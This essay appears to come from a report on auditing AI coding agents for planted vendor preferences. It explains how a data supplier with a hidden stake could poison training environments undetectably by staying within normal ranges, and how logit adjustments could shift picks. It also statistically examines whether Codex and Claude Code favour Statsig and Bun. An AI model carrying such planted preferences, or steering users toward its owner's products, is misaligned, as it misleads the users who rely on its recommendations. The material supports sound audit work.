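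The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each result to 0.025%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting a difference between 60% and 40% then takes about 240 runs in each condition instead of nearly 100. Catal and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. The auditor can also rerun the positive cases with new requests. Of ten false alarms, an average of 0.5 would recur by chance.

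Many differences are real but innocent, and no correction removes them. For example, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite picks Google's services unusually often, but nobody would accuse Amazon of planting that preference. An auditor who tests every vendor and then looks for a motive behind the biggest gap will usually find one, because large software companies have partnerships and investments across the industry. It's better to write down the suspected beneficiary, the expected change and its date before looking at any picks.

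### The supplier who only chooses

In the hardest case, the planter does nothing that would look wrong. For example, a firm might supply a model maker with 1,000 web-development environments, 300 of which come with Marlstone ready to use. The firm's owner has a stake in Marlstone and hasn't told the model maker. The argument that no test of the model can expose this has four premises.

1. The supplier only chooses which products the environments contain. Every task is realistic, every test is fair and Marlstone works as advertised.
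2. A supplier with no stake could have delivered the same 1,000 environments, for instance because Marlstone gives away free test accounts.
3. Training responds to the tasks and not to anyone's motives. The same starting model, tasks and random numbers produce the same weights.
4. Two models with the same weights behave identically in the same software.

So the two suppliers could produce exactly the same model. If they did, neither asking it more questions nor examining its weights would tell the suppliers apart.

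In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proves a related result about models that a company adjusts while they run. Suppose a model picks Marlstone 30% of the time. Software that adds ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, to Marlstone's score and ln(0.2/0.7), or −1.25, to the scores of all its rivals raises that to 80%. From the outside, the adjusted model looks the same as one whose weights give Marlstone 80%. Camargo proves that such an adjustment exists for any target probabilities, provided the model already gives every desired option some chance. Someone with access to the company's servers could still find the adjustment, whereas in the supplier's case there is nothing extra to find, even with full access to the model.

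The second premise is questionable. A disinterested supplier could have delivered the same set, but not necessarily as often as a supplier with a stake in Marlstone. If half of the suppliers with a stake put Marlstone in 300 tasks, and only one in 100 of the others did, the resulting preference would be fifty times as likely to come from a supplier with a stake. The model's behaviour would then be strong evidence of planting, though not proof. But a careful supplier can learn the normal range and stay within it. If ordinary suppliers use Marlstone in 10% of tasks on average, and often in as many as 15%, a planter can settle for 15%. The likelihood ratio would then be close to one, and the auditor would learn almost nothing. The argument therefore works best for modest planted preferences, which may still be worth a lot of money when an agent starts millions of projects.

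### What records can show

Only evidence from outside the model can distinguish the two suppliers. The maker would need to know who wrote each environment, who paid for it and what changed between drafts. Banerjee and Aarne recommend much of this for defending government systems against sabotage. They want developers to log every change to the training data, note where each item came from and when, and record which model wrote any artificial text. They also want more than one person to approve changes to a dataset. For purchased data, they suggest a chain of custody (a record of everyone who handled it). They admit that suppliers don't yet have good methods for proving their data is sound, and that a full record of each training step would require an enormous amount of storage.

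Draft histories could be especially useful. For example, they might show that 200 of the 300 Marlstone tasks originally used PostgreSQL, and that the supplier switched them all in the week after its owner bought the shares. The switch could have an innocent reason, such as PostgreSQL no longer working in the sandbox, which the maker can check by running the old drafts. If they run without problems, and no task ever changed in the other direction, the innocent explanation is much weaker.

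Vendors openly fund tests of their own products, so a payment from a vendor isn't suspicious in itself, but it becomes suspicious when the supplier has hidden it from the agent's maker.

Retraining shows whether a source caused the preference. The maker goes back to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and trains it again without the supplier's tasks. Suppose Marlstone gets 60% of the original model's picks and 25% of the retrained one's. Before blaming the supplier, the maker should also train a model without 1,000 randomly chosen tasks from other suppliers, in case removing any large set of tasks has the same effect. If that model still picks Marlstone 58% of the time, the supplier's tasks are responsible. A better comparison keeps the supplier's tasks but replaces Marlstone with PostgreSQL wherever both would work, so the amount and difficulty of the practice stay the same.

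One run of each kind isn't enough. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training doesn't give exactly the same result twice, which makes it harder for auditors to rule out foul play. Several full runs of a leading model would be very expensive, so a maker would probably use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of the training. A clean result could also mislead if another supplier's tasks favour Marlstone too, because either set of tasks might sustain the preference on its own.

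Retraining would give the same figures for an honest supplier as for one with a hidden stake, but it does produce a short list of people whose records are worth reading. Sometimes the cause is an ordinary mistake. OpenAI traced its "goblin" episode, an unwanted habit in a released model, to a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues note that the problem had gone unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention to it. OpenAI could find the cause because it had run the training. An outside auditor would have had to ask for the records, and someone who planted a preference and arranged it all in conversation may not have left any.

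### Whether intent matters

Perhaps auditors should stop looking for intent, since it is so hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues argue that provider bias can sway users' decisions and help create monopolies whether or not anyone intended it. A programmer who ends up with an unsuitable database pays the same bill either way, and Marlstone's competitors lose the same sales. The first repairs are also the same: the maker can balance the products in its training tasks or have the agent ask before it installs a paid service. Neither requires accusing anyone.

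This is convincing for the measured preference, but not for what the two suppliers may do after the repair. Suppose the maker replaces Marlstone in half of the tasks and the agent's picks return to normal. The honest supplier has no reason to undo this, so the problem is over. The other supplier still owns shares in Marlstone, and next year can deliver a new set that uses it in a slightly smaller proportion of the tasks, which is harder to notice. The maker should also check everything else that supplier has delivered, which would be wasted effort after an honest mistake.

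Intent also affects how far the maker can trust its measurements. An accidental preference usually shows up in ordinary tests because nobody tried to hide it. A planted one might appear only for certain customers, so tests may understate the harm and a repair that looks complete may have missed most of it. The maker can correct the agent's picks without knowing why they were skewed, but it needs the records before deciding whether to buy from that supplier again.

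## A worked case: Statsig, Bun and the companies that bought them

OpenAI and Anthropic have each bought a developer tool that their own agent recommends far more often than the other company's agent does. OpenAI bought Statsig, which sells tools for managing feature flags and for running experiments that show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results. Anthropic bought Bun, a JavaScript runtime, which is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun competes with the older Node.js and can also install packages.

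In Ong's March 2026 comparison, Codex (running GPT-5.3) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) answered the same 60 requests, three times in each of up to five projects. Codex picked Statsig in 20 of 75 answers about feature flags (27%), and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun in 19 of 30 answers about runtimes (63%), against 4 of 30 (13%) for Codex. Both agents could name the other company's product, since Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers and Codex mentioned Bun in 73%.

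Ong avoided a common source of false alarms by including these two categories because of the purchases, rather than searching through hundreds of results for the most suspicious gaps.

### What the companies bought

OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it was buying Statsig (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) gives the price as $1.1 billion, all in stock. OpenAI was already a customer and said that Statsig had "played a central role" in how it released products. Raji, Statsig's founder, was to run product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex. The deal needed regulatory approval at the time, but a later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes Statsig as part of OpenAI and lists Codex and model measurement among the teams that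 use it.

Anthropic announced the Bun purchase on 2 December 2025. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic acquires Bun* that Claude Code had used Bun since July. Anthropic called itself a close partner of Bun "for many months". The companies did not disclose the price, according to *Anthropic Acquires Bun to Accelerate AI Coding Tools*.

OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain different things when their agents pick these products. Statsig has paying customers, so a Codex recommendation can bring OpenAI revenue. Bun is free, and its founder, Jarred Sumner, wrote when announcing the sale that it had no revenue. Anthropic might still gain indirectly, because wider use exposes bugs in software that Claude Code depends on. But the larger gap is for Bun, where the owner's commercial motive is weaker.

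In both cases, people who benefit from the product work at the company that trains the model. Planting a preference deliberately requires this, but it also creates many ways for a preference to develop by accident. Engineers who use Bun every day will probably also use it in sample projects and training tasks, without intending to promote it.

### How certain the gaps are

The Bun gap is 63.3% minus 13.3%, or 50 percentage points. If all 60 answers were independent, the usual 95% interval would be:

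$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.633\times0.367}{30}+\frac{0.133\times0.867}{30}} = 0.50 \pm 0.21$$

That interval runs from about 29 to 71 points. But each agent's 30 answers came from five wordings, each tried three times in each of two projects. In the February survey of Claude Code by Ong and Vikati, the three repeats matched 93% of the time for package managers, a closely related choice. If repeats always matched, each agent would in effect have given ten answers, and the interval would widen to between 13 and 87 points.

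Having only five wordings is another problem. Even if Claude Code picked Bun more often than Codex on all five, the result could be due to chance. If each wording were equally likely to favour either agent, one of them would lead on all five about one time in 16. One of the actual requests also includes the phrase "something faster than what we have", which makes Bun a natural suggestion because its main selling point is speed.

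For that request, Claude Code recommends Bun but explains that the Next.js server would still run on Node.js. Codex recommends keeping Node.js and suggests Bun or pnpm for installing packages faster. Either way, the programmer could end up running the site on Node.js and installing its packages with Bun. Ong's method records Bun for Claude Code and Node.js for Codex, so some of the 50-point gap may reflect a difference in emphasis.

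The Statsig gap is smaller but statistically firmer, because it comes from 25 combinations of wording and project. Even if the three repeats of each combination had always matched, Codex would have picked Statsig in about seven of the 25 and Claude Code in none. If both agents were equally likely to pick Statsig, all seven picks would come from Codex only about once in 200 times.

Ong puts more weight on how often a mention becomes a pick. Codex picked Statsig in 65% of the answers where it mentioned it, and Claude Code in none. For Bun, the rates were 18% for Codex and 66% for Claude Code. This measure adds little to the pick rates. Claude Code names more alternatives per answer than Codex, 2.41 on average against 1.69, so a smaller share of its mentions can become picks.

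### Products that neither company owns

Large gaps also occur where ownership can't be the reason. The table gives some of them from the same study.

| Product | Owned by | Codex | Claude Code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Anthropic | 13% | 63% | 50 pp |
| Cloudflare Workers | neither | 49% | 9% | 40 pp |
| Twilio | neither | 25% | 59% | 34 pp |
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% | 0% | 27 pp |
| Cloudflare Images | neither | 22% | 0% | 22 pp |
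| Vercel Edge | neither | 7% | 24% | 17 pp |

Statsig's gap is smaller than those for Cloudflare Workers, which runs code on servers close to users, and Twilio, which sends text messages. Other products also have no listed picks from one of the agents. Codex picked OneSignal, a notification service, 16 times and Typesense, a search engine, 14 times, but Ong lists no Claude Code picks for either.

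Bun has the largest gap in the study, but there are few serious JavaScript runtimes, so an agent that moves away from Node.js will usually move to Bun. In a category with ten plausible vendors, the same disagreement would be spread over several smaller gaps.

Cloudflare is a poor example of an unconnected vendor because it has commercial ties to OpenAI, such as the hosting arrangement behind Dots that Amplifying describes. Dots launched six months after Ong's test, so that arrangement doesn't show that the companies had a relevant deal in March. Twilio is a better example, and its 34-point gap shows that these two agents can disagree more about a product neither agent's maker owns than they do about Statsig.

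Models from other makers provide another kind of baseline. Ong and Vikati tested 48 requests on which Codex and Claude Code had disagreed. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 picked Statsig in 17% to 24% of their feature-flag answers, although neither maker owns it. Compared with those rates, Codex's 27% looks fairly ordinary and Claude Code's zero looks odd. The comparison probably flatters Codex, since some of the 48 requests may have been included because Codex kept picking Statsig for them.

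The Chinese models fell between Claude Code and Codex, choosing Bun in three or four of ten runtime answers. Three in ten could reflect a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so the sample is too small to show whether Claude Code picks Bun unusually often or Codex unusually seldom. In this later report, Ong and Vikati give Codex's March rate as 2%, which can't be a share of 30 answers, so the original count of four is more likely to be right.

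### Mentions in the agent software

The leaked Claude Code source contains little evidence of a built-in preference. Ong and Vikati found the documentation sites of both Bun and Node.js on its list of preapproved websites, so neither has an advantage there. Their inventory of vendor names leaves out Statsig, but it also leaves out LaunchDarkly and PostHog, which Claude Code has picked. Claude Code is distributed as a Bun program, but such programs are self-contained, so installing it doesn't add Bun to the user's project.

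However, OpenAI lists a Statsig plugin that lets people create and change feature flags in Codex. The listing is undated, and Ong doesn't mention any plugins in the test setup. If the plugin had been active, it could have added Statsig's name to the model's context before the user asked anything.

Web search is a more likely influence. When asked for the best feature-flag platform for a Next.js project, Codex chose Statsig and cited ten web pages, four of them about Statsig. Claude Code cited nothing, chose PostHog and ranked Statsig fourth, even though it said Statsig's free allowance was 500 million events a month. Codex put the allowance at only 2 million and linked to Statsig's price list.

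Search could also have lowered Codex's use of Bun. When Codex advised staying with Node.js, it cited a Vercel page that still described Bun support as a beta feature. A model answering from its training data might lack that information or fail to use it. So Codex's more frequent searching could by itself have raised Statsig and lowered Bun in its answers. These are only two examples, and the agent still chooses what to search for and which pages to rely on. Repeating the requests with search switched off in both agents would show how much of each gap remains.

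### The date test

Both models came out after both purchases. Deskree reported in February 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of Opus 4.6. The releases came about five months after the Statsig announcement and two months after the Bun one, so the timing allows for an effect of ownership in either case.

News of Anthropic's purchase of Bun can't have reached Opus 4.6 through pretraining text, because the model's training cutoff was August 2025, more than three months before the purchase. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can come later, but the model was released only two months after the announcement. Ong gives no cutoff for GPT-5.3, so the same check isn't possible for Statsig.

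OpenAI also used Statsig before buying it, and Anthropic was already building Claude Code with Bun in July 2025, before it bought Bun. If familiarity inside the companies caused the agents' preferences, those preferences could have appeared before the purchases.

For Bun, we can compare models released before and after the purchase. Amplifying's *bun* breaks down the February package-manager results, in which pnpm led and Bun had 20%. Bun's share was 20% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released before the purchase, and for Opus 4.6, which it released afterwards. This was true in both the Next.js project and the browser app.

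The flat result is weak evidence that the purchase changed nothing. Each model gave 15 answers per project, so Bun received exactly three picks in all six combinations of model and project. If the answers were independent and the true rate were 20%, that would happen about once in 4,000 times. The more likely explanation is that one of the five wordings produced Bun every time and the other four never did. In that case, the purchase could have noticeably increased the models' tendency to pick Bun without changing any of the results. All three models also came out after July 2025, so none of them shows what Claude picked before Claude Code adopted Bun.

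There is less evidence on Statsig. Amplifying's published comparisons include no OpenAI model from before the purchase, so Codex's 27% can't be compared with an earlier figure. The February survey does show that Claude models rarely chose Statsig even before Opus 4.6. Custom code, LaunchDarkly and PostHog took 75 of the 80 feature-flag picks across the three models, so Statsig got at most five.

A third purchase provides a cleaner baseline, because the models tested were already public before the deal was announced. On 19 March 2026, OpenAI said it would buy Astral, which makes the Python tools Ruff and uv. *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared the same two agents on 630 Python requests. Ruff made up 45% of Codex's picks and 49% of Claude Code's, and uv made up 28% of each. Those shares cover seven categories, including some where neither tool is an option, so the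 gaps within a relevant category could be wider. Still, the results showed no sign that Codex favoured tools OpenAI was about to own.

Repeating that study on newer models would allow a before-and-after comparison, but Ruff has little room to rise because it already received every pick for linting (automatic checks for mistakes in code). Astral's type checker, ty, would be a more informative test. In March, both agents recommended Microsoft's Pyright in the published example, and Codex's answer included the caveat that ty was still in beta. If Codex switched to ty well before other agents did, it would be hard to explain the change by saying ty was more common in old training data.

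### The verdict so far

Codex and Claude Code almost certainly differ in how often they pick Statsig, and very probably differ on Bun. The evidence doesn't show that ownership caused either difference. The gap for Statsig is well within the range of gaps for products neither company owns, and models from companies with no stake in Statsig pick it nearly as often as Codex does. Bun is the stronger candidate for vendor bias, but the evidence for that depends on five wordings, and Claude Code's long use of Bun would explain a preference as well as the purchase would.

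Both gaps favour the owner. If ownership made no difference and each gap were equally likely to go either way, both would favour the owner one time in four, so the direction alone can raise the odds of an ownership effect at most fourfold. Much of that increase supports innocent familiarity rather than planting. Nothing here points specifically to planting, since nobody has found a trigger, a sudden rise after either deal or a record of anyone arranging it.

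The test that would change this verdict most is to run older and newer models from both makers in the same agent software, with web search off. GPT-5, from August 2025, predates the Statsig purchase, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, predates Claude Code's move to Bun. If the makers no longer offer those models, copies saved inside the companies would do. The investigator should give Kimi and GLM the same requests, as controls. The investigator should also check the agent software for traces of Bun, because OpenCode, the obvious neutral choice, is built with it.

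Testing new wordings would be more useful than repeating the same ones. About 45 different requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 27%. If GPT-5 picks Statsig as often as GPT-5.3 does, the purchase didn't create the preference. If GPT-5.3 picks Statsig much more often than GPT-5 does, while how often the two models pick Twilio and OneSignal doesn't change and neither do the control models' picks, OpenAI would have good reason to check the training tasks it added after September 2025 for Statsig and to find out who included it.
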